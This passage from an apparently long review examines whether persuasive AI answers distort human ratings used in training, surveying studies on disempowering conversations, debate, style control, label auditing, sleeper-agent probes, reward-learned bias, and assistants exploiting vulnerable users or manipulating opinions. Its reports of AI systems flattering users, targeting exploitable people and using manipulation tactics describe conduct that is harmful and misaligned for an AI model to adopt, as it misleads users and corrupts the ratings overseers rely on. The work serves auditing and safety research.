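Ratings from a deployed assistant can cover decisions that matter more to people than a fictional purchase. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where some of them work. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their own value judgements, or leading them to act against their values.

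One language model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical requests. A stronger model rated each kind of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For moderate and severe cases, it also checked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had drafted. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% carried a severe risk of distorting beliefs. In 0.048%, there were signs that users' beliefs had been distorted, and in 0.018%, there were signs that users had taken actions their values did not support.

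On a validation set, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a one-level error between mild and moderate changes whether a conversation counts as risky.

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation for all three kinds of risk, and this held across subject areas. The share was also above average in conversations with signs of actual belief distortion, but it was substantially below average in those where users seemed to have acted, or made value judgements, against their own values.

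This contrast fits the idea that approval falls once people recognise a harm. Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them, while users who had sent messages drafted by the assistant sometimes wrote that they should have trusted their own intuition. But the classification method partly creates this contrast. Expressing regret was one sign of harmful action, so the method selected dissatisfied users. Signs of belief distortion included grateful remarks, such as telling the assistant that it had opened the user's eyes, so the method probably selected satisfied users in that category.

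The study also does not measure a reversal rate, because it compares different conversations rather than following one person from a first rating to a second. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less disempowering reply. They may have liked the assistant's warmth, received help they valued, or already held the belief that the assistant confirmed. Users also chose whether to leave a rating, and each rating covered a whole conversation. Someone who regretted the advice a month later and never returned would not be counted among the regretful users.

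Users' higher approval of disempowering replies may not carry over fully into training either. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to select the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. This selection did not make disempowering replies much more or less common, so the model neither reproduced users' apparent preference for them nor counteracted it.

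### Hearing the other side before judging again

When an outcome would take too long to observe, the developer can show raters an opposing argument instead. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on factual claims about COVID-19. Participants with either mainstream or sceptical views of the disease judged a claim true or false, discussed it with one or two AI systems for three rounds, and judged it again. In half of the 896 sessions, two AI systems argued opposite sides. In the other half, a single AI adviser argued for one side, which was equally likely to be right or wrong.

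Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% after conversations with a single adviser. The paper's figures also imply the following rates at which people changed their answers:

| What people heard | Changed a right answer | Changed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser who agreed with them | 10% | 19% |
| An adviser who disagreed with them | 51% | 75% |
| A debate between two AI systems | 15% | 45% |

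About 14% of people changed their answer even when the adviser supported it, so a developer shouldn't attribute every reversal to a rebuttal. These people are not a true control group, because they had received arguments.

The second row shows that a rebuttal from a lone adviser who was wrong persuaded half of the people who had the right answer to abandon it. A developer who treated these reversals as proof that the original judgements were distorted would replace many good labels with bad ones. Debate changed fewer answers, but people who heard one were about three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one, compared with one and a half times for people who heard a disagreeing adviser.

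*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. Each participant judged only one debate or consultation, so earlier sessions could not affect later ones. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultations with a single adviser. However, the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy might have risen somewhat if participants had simply answered again. A control group that answered again without a debate would have shown by how much.

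Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related claim after the debate, to see whether they had learned something general. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before to 58.4% after, but the increase was not statistically significant. Replacing human judges with weaker AI models did not reliably help. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a decline that could be due to chance.

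Both experiments test whether opposing arguments can correct people's judgements. Neither measures how much an AI system had distorted those judgements beforehand, because participants gave their first answers before any AI system had tried to persuade them. Someone who has already read a convincing false answer may be harder to correct.

### Training a detector of manipulation

A warning could point out the persuasion techniques in an answer, rather than dispute its claims as a rebuttal does. Alignment researchers have discussed building such warnings by training one AI system to persuade people of both true and false statements. A second system would look for techniques that are more common in the false cases and describe them clearly enough for people to recognise. A third would learn to flag those techniques in other systems' answers, and people would check a random sample of the flags.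 Developers would repeat the process with each new generation of AI systems, so that the detector learns new techniques before those systems reach the public.

A flag would rarely be conclusive. Suppose a fifth of answers are false and a technique appears three times as often in false answers as in true ones. An answer that uses the technique is then false with probability

$$\frac{0.2 \times 3}{0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 43\%$$

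That would justify a closer look but not automatic rejection. Raters could judge an answer, see the detector's flag, and judge the answer again, while a control group does the same with flags placed at random. If both groups withdraw approval equally often, raters are reacting to the warning rather than to anything the detector found.

This is still a proposal, with no experimental results. The research could produce skilled manipulators and a catalogue of techniques that people could misuse. A system that learns which techniques get flagged may switch to others. The detector could use signs that people don't understand, but then it would be hard to check whether it still works on new kinds of answers.

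### Raters who never change their minds

A low reversal rate is weak evidence that the original ratings were sound, because the most persuaded raters may be the least willing to reconsider. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate corrected 62% of wrong answers from people who started with low confidence but only 33% from those who started with high confidence. The Claude users who kept believing false claims are a more serious example, since they often took further conversation as confirmation.

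An AI's influence on some raters may fade if they wait before rating. In political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI systems' influence on opinions had disappeared after five to ten months. But few developers would wait that long for a label, and an assistant may reinforce the changed opinions of users who keep consulting it.

A developer can test whether a persuasive answer still influences raters after a correction by showing a fact check to some raters before the answer and to others after it. One group reads a persuasive wrong answer, rates it, reads the fact check and rates the answer again. A second group reads the fact check first, then reads and rates the answer. If 25% of the first group still approve of the answer at the end, compared with 10% of the second, the 15-point difference suggests that the answer still had some influence after the correction. Part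 of the difference could come from reluctance to contradict an earlier rating, so a third group should read the answer first but rate it only after the fact check.

This design can detect persuasion that a reversal rate misses. But it fails if the AI system has also misled the people who supply the facts, as does a comparison with reference answers.

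## Can a finished set of ratings be searched for signs of distortion?

Wording experiments, rebuttals and second ratings all need more work from raters. If the raters are no longer available, an auditor has only the stored data: the prompts, the answers, the recorded choices, and sometimes an ID for each rater and a time for each choice. Persuasion may have left a pattern in these records. But the auditor cannot separate an answer's quality from its persuasiveness using choices alone, so a search is mainly useful for finding labels, or features of the answers, to check by other means.

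### Adjusting for style

The simplest search looks for a style that raters favour. Chatbot Arena ranks AI systems by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that launched the site, describes a version of the model with added terms for style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Bigl(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k\,(s_{A,k} - s_{B,k})\Bigr)$$

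Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two systems. The amount of style feature $k$ in A's answer is $s_{A,k}$, and $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly votes are associated with that feature. According to Arena, which now runs the site, the first version had four features: the answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The ranking changed when the model included them.

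*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added the number of emojis and how positive an answer sounds to the factors a ranking adjusts for. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another ranking that also adjusts for loading time, which can influence a vote but can't be seen in the text.

An auditor needs only the votes, the answers and the names of the systems to run this regression, but $\gamma_k$ is hard to interpret. Suppose systems X and Y win equally often when their answers are the same length, but X wins 65% of the contests in which its answer is longer. If X writes the longer answer 80% of the time and otherwise matches Y's length, it wins 62% of contests overall. Adjusting for length removes this lead and ranks the two as equals. The same votes could arise because X pads its answers, in which case the adjustment is fair, or because X adds useful steps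 when a question needs them, in which case the adjustment removes credit that X deserves.

The team that presented Arena's *sentiment control* acknowledged that its analysis is observational and that positive wording may go with better answers, so the adjustment may remove real differences in quality. It can also remove too little, because it covers only the features that someone chose to measure. For example, an invented statistic in a plain sentence hardly changes an answer's length or formatting.

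### Finding features that nobody listed

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find the features automatically. The researchers convert each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to represent these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep a description only if it predicts where the feature occurs in other pairs.

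The last step is a regression for each feature $j$:

$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

where $z_j$ is how much more of the feature the first answer has, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. The coefficient $\beta_j$ therefore describes the preference for the feature among answers of similar length.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets. Several of the features they found resemble persuasion:

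| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's public dataset) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and omits criticism | +12 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Claims it can generate images instead of admitting it can't | −3 points |

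The first row could mean that raters reward false confidence, or that they dislike unhelpful answers, since the feature combines uncertainty with evasion. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these choices may learn to avoid expressing uncertainty even when it is appropriate. In PRISM, where researchers encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects, raters preferred neutrality to firm opinions, so an auditor can't assume that a feature has the same effect in every dataset.

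A surprising coefficient may also have an ordinary explanation. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 points less often, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the prompts asked. Testing many features also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 200 features at the usual 5% significance level should expect about ten, even if none of the features has an effect.

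Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because raters may choose mostly on correctness there, and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. So their results can't show whether raters rewarded definitive answers that were wrong. An auditor with some reference answers could run the regression separately on pairs of wrong answers, where a preference for certainty would be harder to justify.

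The features accounted for about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices, so they did not describe the whole pattern. Movva and colleagues report that their method still found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier method that turns preference data into written principles people can inspect for bias.

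A developer can also act on the findings. The strongest preference in Chatbot Arena was against refusals, which lowered the win rate by 31 points, and in many of these pairs the other answer contained harmful material. The researchers reversed the labels of 1,000 such pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, with no measurable loss on other tests. These users had probably not been misled, since they voted for what they had asked for. The search can therefore find preferences that a developer may not want to train on, even if they don't come from distortion.

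### Tracing a fault to individual labels

Influence functions estimate how much a single label contributes to a reward model's mistakes. The auditor needs a small set of trusted comparisons and a reward model trained on the stored labels. The influence of label $i$ is the rate at which the model's error on the trusted set would change if that label counted slightly more in training:

$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

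The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ describes how the model's error on label $i$ changes with its parameters, and $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ does the same for the trusted comparisons. The matrix $H$ accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each parameter. A positive score means learning from the label makes the model worse on the trusted comparisons.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on sets of 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They reversed 6.56% of the labels in one set to favour longer answers and 4.17% in another to favour sycophantic ones. The trusted set for length contained 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred answer was helpful and short, and the trusted set for sycophancy contained 171 in which it was helpful and objective.

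A planted label had a higher influence score than an untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for sycophancy. Other statistical detectors reached about 60% (chance is 50%). Sycophancy is harder to detect because it depends on what the user said.

The researchers then searched the original labels, without planting any errors. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, judged the 100 labels with the highest scores and 100 random ones without seeing the original choices.

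| Trusted set | Labels checked | Judges disagreed with label | Judges agreed | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers preferred | 100 flagged | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Short answers preferred | 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Objective answers preferred | 100 flagged | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Objective answers preferred | 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

In the length test, the judges were 3.6 times as likely to reject a flagged label as a random one. The flags are therefore a good guide to which labels people should recheck, but deleting every flagged label would also remove many sound ones. Min and colleagues call the rejected labels mislabelled, though the only evidence is that the new judges preferred the other answer. A label from a careless click would look the same as one from a persuaded rater, and an answer that misled the original rater might mislead the judges too.

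The choice of trusted comparisons also determines what the method flags. When Min and colleagues replaced the short preferred answers in these comparisons with long ones, a planted label outscored an untouched one only 20% of the time, so the method mostly flagged the wrong labels. With trusted comparisons from a different dataset, the planted label scored higher 62% of the time. About 50 well-chosen comparisons worked nearly as well as the full set, and experts could check that many carefully. But if persuasive answers misled the experts, the method would flag the raters who had not been misled.

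### Looking for inconsistent raters

If the data include rater IDs, the auditor can check whether each person judges similar cases alike. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this check to PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people gave numerical scores. The researchers counted a pair of similar prompts as inconsistent if the same person's scores for them differed by at least 15 points. Inconsistency was common among typical annotators, not just a few unreliable ones.

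The researchers argue that some annotators' responses express no real preference. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The result depends heavily on whose ratings the developer keeps, but a large change doesn't show that the remaining annotators were right.

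These signs can also appear without distortion. Software may classify two prompts as similar when they differ in a detail that justifies different scores, or the rater may have learned something between the two ratings. Removing raters can also shift an average by chance, so the auditor should compare the filtered results with the results of removing the same number of raters at random.

Consistency is a particularly poor test for persuasion because a persuasive style can mislead the same rater every time. Suppose one rater approves every wrong answer that sounds confident, while another catches half of them. The second rater is less consistent, but filtering out that rater's ratings would raise the approval rate for these wrong answers from 75% to 100%.

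*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* describes a different remedy, which estimates each annotator's reliability and gives more weight to labels with high consensus. This can reduce random noise, but if the same answer misled all the raters, it would give extra weight to their shared error.

Consistency checks are also hard to apply to ordinary users. They choose their own questions, and a platform cannot require them to rate similar answers again.

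### Comparing trained reward models

Corrupted labels may also change what a reward model learns. To see how visible such changes are, Wu randomly reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training comparisons. Wu then tested how well reward models trained on these labels predicted raters' choices in 8,552 other comparisons with unaltered labels.

For the smaller of two kinds of model, reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. Reversing 30% lowered accuracy by only 4.5 points, even though the model's preference switched in about a fifth of the test comparisons. Accuracy changes slowly because it records only which answer scores higher. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model,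 and about 33% for the larger one, which has two billion parameters.

Wu used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers. When half of the training labels were reversed, the chosen answers were scored no higher than random ones by a model trained on the original labels. The corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the answers were improving.

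Wu also tried two tests that compare models trained on different labels:

- The first compared five models trained on the original labels with five trained on corrupted ones. It checked whether the two groups differed more than groups formed by shuffling the models. This test detected even 10% corruption.
- The second, McNemar's test, compared two models by counting the comparisons that only one of them predicted correctly. It detected 10% corruption in 64% of trials and 20% corruption in all of them.

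These tests require several trained models or a reference known to be undistorted, and an auditor with one finished dataset may have neither. An older batch of labels could serve as the reference, but a difference might come from new topics, different raters or better answers rather than distortion.

The test labels in Wu's experiment had no planted errors, so corrupted training data could lower the measured accuracy. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a test cannot reveal a bias if its labels come from the same affected raters as the training data. A model that has learned the bias will agree with those raters, so its accuracy may not fall.

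Random reversals are an imperfect stand-in for persuasion in any case. If a share $p$ of raters would prefer an answer and a share $s$ of labels is reversed at random, the recorded share becomes

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p)$$

Suppose that 35% of raters would prefer the false answer about muscle if it lacked its reassuring tone. Reversing 10% of the labels at random raises its share to 38%, and reversing fewer than half can't give it a majority. A tone worth one point on the Bradley-Terry scale raises its share from 35% to 59%. Random reversals weaken every preference, whereas persuasion can strengthen some and overturn others. Wu's detection rates therefore don't indicate how much persuasion the same tests would detect.

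Wu made the errors somewhat more realistic by choosing which labels to reverse. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps changed 40% of the smaller model's preferences, compared with 23% for the 30% with the largest gaps. A persuasive tone may well matter most in close comparisons, so errors there could do disproportionate harm. But Wu's reversals still didn't favour any particular style.

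*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) models label reversals whose probability depends on features of the comparison. This is closer to persuasion, since confident wording could be one of those features. The auditor would still need evidence that choices associated with confident wording are errors, because raters might simply prefer that wording.

### Looking for changes over time

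Timestamps let the auditor see whether raters' preferences changed during a session or over several months. In September 2026, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk proposed this check as part of an audit to test their hypothesis that distressing working conditions shift raters' judgement. They published the proposal without results, and the audit would look for effects of strain rather than persuasion.

They expect strain to produce gradual changes within a rater's session and larger changes on distressing topics. Many raters' scores might also shift at the same time, for example after new instructions or a sudden increase in disturbing material. Datasets rarely record how much disturbing material raters have seen, so the auditor would estimate it from the share of sensitive prompts in a rater's recent work. Gaps between timestamps would show how long the rater had been working. Without rater IDs,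 the auditor could still look for sudden changes in the data as a whole.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would consider their hypothesis weaker if preferences stayed stable after the auditor controlled for topic, instructions and the version of the AI system. Even a change that remained after these controls would not show what caused it. Their most direct prediction is that raters increasingly favour unconditional validation as they are exposed to more distressing content, but testing this requires private data on individual raters.

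An auditor looking for persuasion could use the same method, with the arrival of a new version of the AI system as the event. Suppose raters chose the more assertive answer 55% of the time before the new version arrived and 63% afterwards, with 1,000 independent comparisons in each period. Chance is unlikely to explain a change that large. But the new version's assertive answers might be either more persuasive or correct more often.

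Some datasets may contain answers that raters judged both before and after the change. If approval of these old answers also rose, the raters or their instructions had changed. If it stayed the same, the new answers probably explain the rise in approval, and the auditor would need reference answers to find out whether the new answers had improved.

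## Can the trained system be examined instead of the raters?

Stored ratings reveal little about why raters chose as they did, and the raters may not know either. The system trained on those ratings may provide better evidence. An auditor can ask it the same question hundreds of times, change one sentence about the user and compare the answers, or inspect its internal calculations. These tests don't require raters, so they can be much larger than a rating experiment. But they show only how the system behaves, and the auditor still has to work out whether that behaviour affected the ratings.

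### Reading the system's internal state

As a language model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the text, such as whether a program the model wrote is wrong.

Wen and colleagues tested a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues published in 2024. Building it takes only two short texts, one in which an AI system answers yes when asked whether it is helpful and one in which it answers no. Subtracting the model's activations on one text from its activations on the other gives a direction, and the probe scores later outputs by how far their activations lie along it. Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method by training a small neural network on the activations, and reported the best result from many settings.

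The usual measure of such a detector is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{bad}} > S_{\text{good}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{bad}} = S_{\text{good}})$$

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their probe on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe scored 99.3%, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Wen and colleagues trained a model on flawed rewards, and human evaluators often approved its wrong outputs. Probing did little better than guessing on that model.

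A near-perfect score therefore shows that a detector works on the kind of fault used to test it, which may not be the kind that ratings produce. Researchers often test detectors on planted faults because they know where those faults are, but planted faults may be easier to find. The sleeper agent behaves differently when its trigger appears, and that change could leave a strong trace in its activations. A model trained on flawed rewards may write all its programs in the same way, including the wrong ones. If its activations don't differ between correct and wrong programs, a probe can't tell them apart. Wen and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a better probe might still succeed.

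### A biased system whose raters judged well

Even an obvious bias does not prove that a system misled its raters. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026, ICML) shows how sound judgements can train a bias into a system. This happens through confounding, where two things occur together so often that their effects cannot be separated in the data.

Suppose a system's better answers also tend to promote a brand, and raters choose them only for their quality. As in the earlier example about muscle, the labels cannot show how much of the raters' preference for an answer is due to its quality. A reward model may therefore learn to reward promotion as well as quality, or instead of it.

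To demonstrate this, the researchers fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to have such a fault. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the model gave a mixture of good answers that used the word "AI", often needlessly, and poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked answers to each prompt formed a training pair. In 41% of the pairs, only the higher-ranked answer contained "AI", while in 0.1% only the lower-ranked one did. When 20 people chose the best and worst answers to about 1,000 prompts, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

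When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings scored the one with "AI" higher in 77% of such pairs. After reinforcement learning, nearly all of the system's answers contained the word, up from 19%.

GPT-4.1, acting as the rater, chose the better answers and would have rated them at least as highly without the word "AI". By the definition of persuasion-induced distortion, the word therefore did not raise GPT-4.1's ratings. Someone who examined only the finished system might wrongly conclude that its raters were biased toward the word.

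The bias can grow even without a biased reward model. Hahm and colleagues used four independent reward models to pick the best of up to 16 answers from the system. All four usually preferred answers without the word, but it still became more common as the number of candidates grew, because the answers that contained it were better. When the researchers made the two kinds of answer similar in quality, the increase disappeared.

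An auditor who finds that a system flatters its users therefore needs to know whether raters liked the flattery or the answers that came with it. The comparison that cleared GPT-4.1 is essentially the wording experiment described earlier, and running it with human raters would show which they liked.

### Searching for two kinds of answer

Hahm and colleagues also proposed a way to detect this fault. If a system gives both high-quality biased answers and low-quality unbiased ones, its answers to a single prompt should form two clusters with different rewards. The test has four steps:

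1. Sample 512 answers to each of 200 prompts and score them with the reward model.
2. Represent each answer by a list of numbers, the activations of Qwen2.5-7B at the end of the answer.
3. Divide the answers to each prompt into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. Using 256 of the answers, find the direction in the activations that best separates the halves, a technique called linear discriminant analysis.
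4. Place the other 256 answers along that direction and apply the dip test, which checks whether they form more than one cluster. Flag the prompt if a single cluster would produce such a pattern less than 1% of the time.

The test flagged 50 of the 200 prompts for the biased system and two for a baseline model fine-tuned on an ordinary preference dataset. Chance could explain two flags at this threshold. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", so the test also gave a clue to the trigger.

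It was less reliable for individual prompts, with an AUROC of 0.74 for distinguishing those with the trigger from those without. The paper also reports a "false positive rate" of 56%. This appears to be the share of flags that were wrong, because an appendix gives a precision of 0.44, meaning that 44% of the flags were correct. The term normally refers to the share of prompts without the trigger that were flagged.

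That makes about 22 correct flags and 28 false alarms. According to the appendix, the test also found 56% of the prompts that contained the trigger, so there were about 39 such prompts. The test therefore wrongly flagged about 28 of the other 161, or 17%. This reading fits the source dataset, where about 20% of prompts contain the trigger.

Some false alarms came from prompts for which none of the 512 answers was biased. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the reward model was also separating good unbiased answers from poor ones. If a system sometimes refuses a request and sometimes complies, its answers might also form two clusters for a reason unrelated to bias. The test could also miss a persuasive system if training made every answer slightly more assertive, because the answers would then form only one cluster.

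The result is therefore a reason to inspect the flagged answers, and it comes from a system built to have the pattern the test is meant to detect. The paper acknowledges that it is still unknown whether ordinary training produces alignment tampering.

### Behaviour that appears only with some users

The cluster test, like any test of a system's behaviour, depends on having the right prompts. Williams and colleagues showed this in 2024 when they ran models trained on their simulated users through two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. Even when all the users in training were exploitable, meaning they would reward harmful advice, the scores often barely changed. When only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations were exploitable, the scores were no different from the original model's.

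The tests missed the behaviour because their questions did not resemble conversations with the users the model had learned to exploit. Adding standard safety data to the training made the tests more misleading, because it improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice in the therapy conversations.

An auditor who tests the model with descriptions of users who seem vulnerable could miss the harmful behaviour, because the trait that triggers it may have nothing to do with vulnerability. In a follow-up experiment, half of the users were exploitable, and the only clue was their favourite colour, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to give harmful advice to users who liked red, and learned it faster than when the descriptions had called exploitable users gullible.

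The model's own explanations were not much help either. When Williams and colleagues let it reason in writing before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even if that meant misreading the user's situation. Other research has found that such written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it can be as unreliable as a rater's explanation of a rating.

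The models were fairly small, and the experiments do not show how often training produces such behaviour in deployed systems.

### How a small group disappears in an average

Ratings can hide the same problem. Suppose that 2% of raters are vulnerable to a system's new persuasive style, which raises their approval of its wrong answers from 25% to 75%. The other 98% do not respond to the style and approve about half of the wrong answers, as before. Overall approval rises by only one point:

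$$0.02 \times 50 = 1$$

With the same 5% test and 80% power as in the wording experiment, detecting a rise from 50% to 51% would take

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.25 + 0.25)}{0.01^2} \approx 39{,}000$$

ratings per group, assuming one rating from each person. If the developer could identify the vulnerable raters and compare only them, the calculation would be

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.1875 + 0.1875)}{0.50^2} \approx 12$$

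The formula is only approximate for such small groups, so a careful researcher would use somewhat more than a dozen. Even an imperfect way of identifying vulnerable raters would help a great deal. The middle row of the table assumes a questionnaire that picks out a tenth of all raters, including all the vulnerable ones.

| Raters compared | Share who are vulnerable | Rise in approval | Ratings needed per group |
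|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2% | 1 point | about 39,000 |
| Those picked out by the questionnaire | 20% | 10 points | about 390 |
| Only the vulnerable | 100% | 50 points | about 12 |

A developer would have to screen about 600 people to find 12 vulnerable raters, but that is still far fewer than 39,000. Knowing what to screen for is the difficult part, and examining the system can help. If the system gives different advice to people who mention money trouble, for example, the developer has a reason to study raters with money trouble separately.

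### Changing one fact about the user

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) have since found a systematic way to look for such differences. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, they studied customer-service assistants whose operator, the business deploying them, gives them a hidden sales goal. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended without a goal, then instructed it to promote the other. They tested 15 models on up to 540 everyday decisions, such as whether to accept a travel voucher or a refund.

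Each customer's message came in two versions that differed by one sentence. In one pair, the customer said either that money was extremely tight or that it was not an issue. Two language models judged whether the reply used that statement as a reason or as pressure to accept the promoted option. If $e$ is the share of replies that did so, the targeting effect is

$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}})$$

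This subtracts any increase in pressure that the goal causes for all customers alike. In the nine models with publicly available weights, the effect of an openly stated goal was 10.4 percentage points for money trouble and 6.7 for emotional distress. Of all 15 models, 12 exploited at least one of these two vulnerabilities. But customers who said they knew little about the subject faced slightly less exploitation than those who claimed to know it well, so an auditor can guess wrong about who is at risk.

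To adapt this design to a system trained on ratings, a developer could compare its replies before and after training instead of with and without a goal. Suppose the system encouraged a risky plan in 5% of its replies to all users before training, and in 30% of replies to anxious users and 7% of replies to calm ones after it. The rate rose by 25 points for anxious users and 2 points for calm ones, so the targeting effect is 23 points. As the favourite-colour experiment shows, this works only if the developer groups users by the right trait.

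Jiang and colleagues also trained detectors to tell exploitative replies from ordinary sales talk. The best one used both the customer's message and the reply, and was right 83% of the time. It did worse when the customer was vulnerable, possibly because a sympathetic reply and an exploitative one mention the same troubles.

Like the probe's performance, the detectors' performance depended on which faults the researchers had used to develop them. Detectors trained on three types of customer statement and tested on a fourth had an AUROC of 73.0%, compared with 84.0% for detectors trained on the same number of replies covering all four. The detectors also performed poorly at telling whether a sales push came from a hidden goal when the operator had told the assistant to conceal that goal. On models from outside the training data, their AUROC for this task was 53%, but it rose to 84% when the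 training examples included concealed goals.

In this experiment, the exploitation came from an operator's instructions rather than from training on ratings. The researchers also measured only what the assistants wrote, so the results do not show whether real customers would have given in to the pressure.

### From persuasive behaviour to persuaded people

A much larger experiment at Google DeepMind, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), measured both the behaviour and its effects. The 10,101 participants, from Britain, the United States and India, gave their opinion on a question of public policy, investment or health before and after either reading one-sided cards or talking to Gemini 3 Pro. The model had a hidden goal of changing their opinion in a particular direction. For some participants, the researchers told it to use specific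 manipulative tactics. For others, they specified no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone.

In the policy conversations, another language model checked each response for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the version instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% from the version without those instructions. Both versions changed people's opinions more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two.

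People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or encouraged distrust of the participant's surroundings. These correlations are exploratory, and the direction of causation is unclear. For example, the model may have appealed to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

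The tactics may still matter in some settings. Instructions to manipulate increased some changes of opinion about investments and health, and the two versions may have differed in effectiveness in the policy conversations even though the difference was not significant. The participants were also forming opinions rather than rating answers. Even so, the results make it hard to infer how a system affects people from the number of tactics in its responses.

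Therefore, if a developer finds that training tripled the use of such tactics, this does not show that the tactics raised the ratings. Raters may have ignored them, disliked them or, as in the alignment tampering experiment, accepted them for the sake of better answers. Finding few tactics would not show that the ratings are undistorted either, because the version of Gemini that used them less often still changed people's minds. It may have persuaded people in ways the checker did not count, or the checker may have missed some tactics.

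The developer has to return to human raters to connect the system's behaviour to the ratings. If the trained system treats anxious users differently, for example, the developer could run the wording experiment separately with anxious and calm raters. If the suspect wording raised approval only among the anxious raters, that would show that it influences their ratings.

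## How do courts infer influence on a mind they cannot examine?

Courts have long had to connect one party's conduct to its effect on another person's mind. They may have to decide whether a woman who has since died wrote her will freely, or why officials left certain people off a jury list. They often have to rely on circumstantial evidence, which is facts that support an inference about something nobody observed directly. Courts have developed rules about how much of this evidence is enough and which side has to supply more when it isn't.

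### Wills made under pressure

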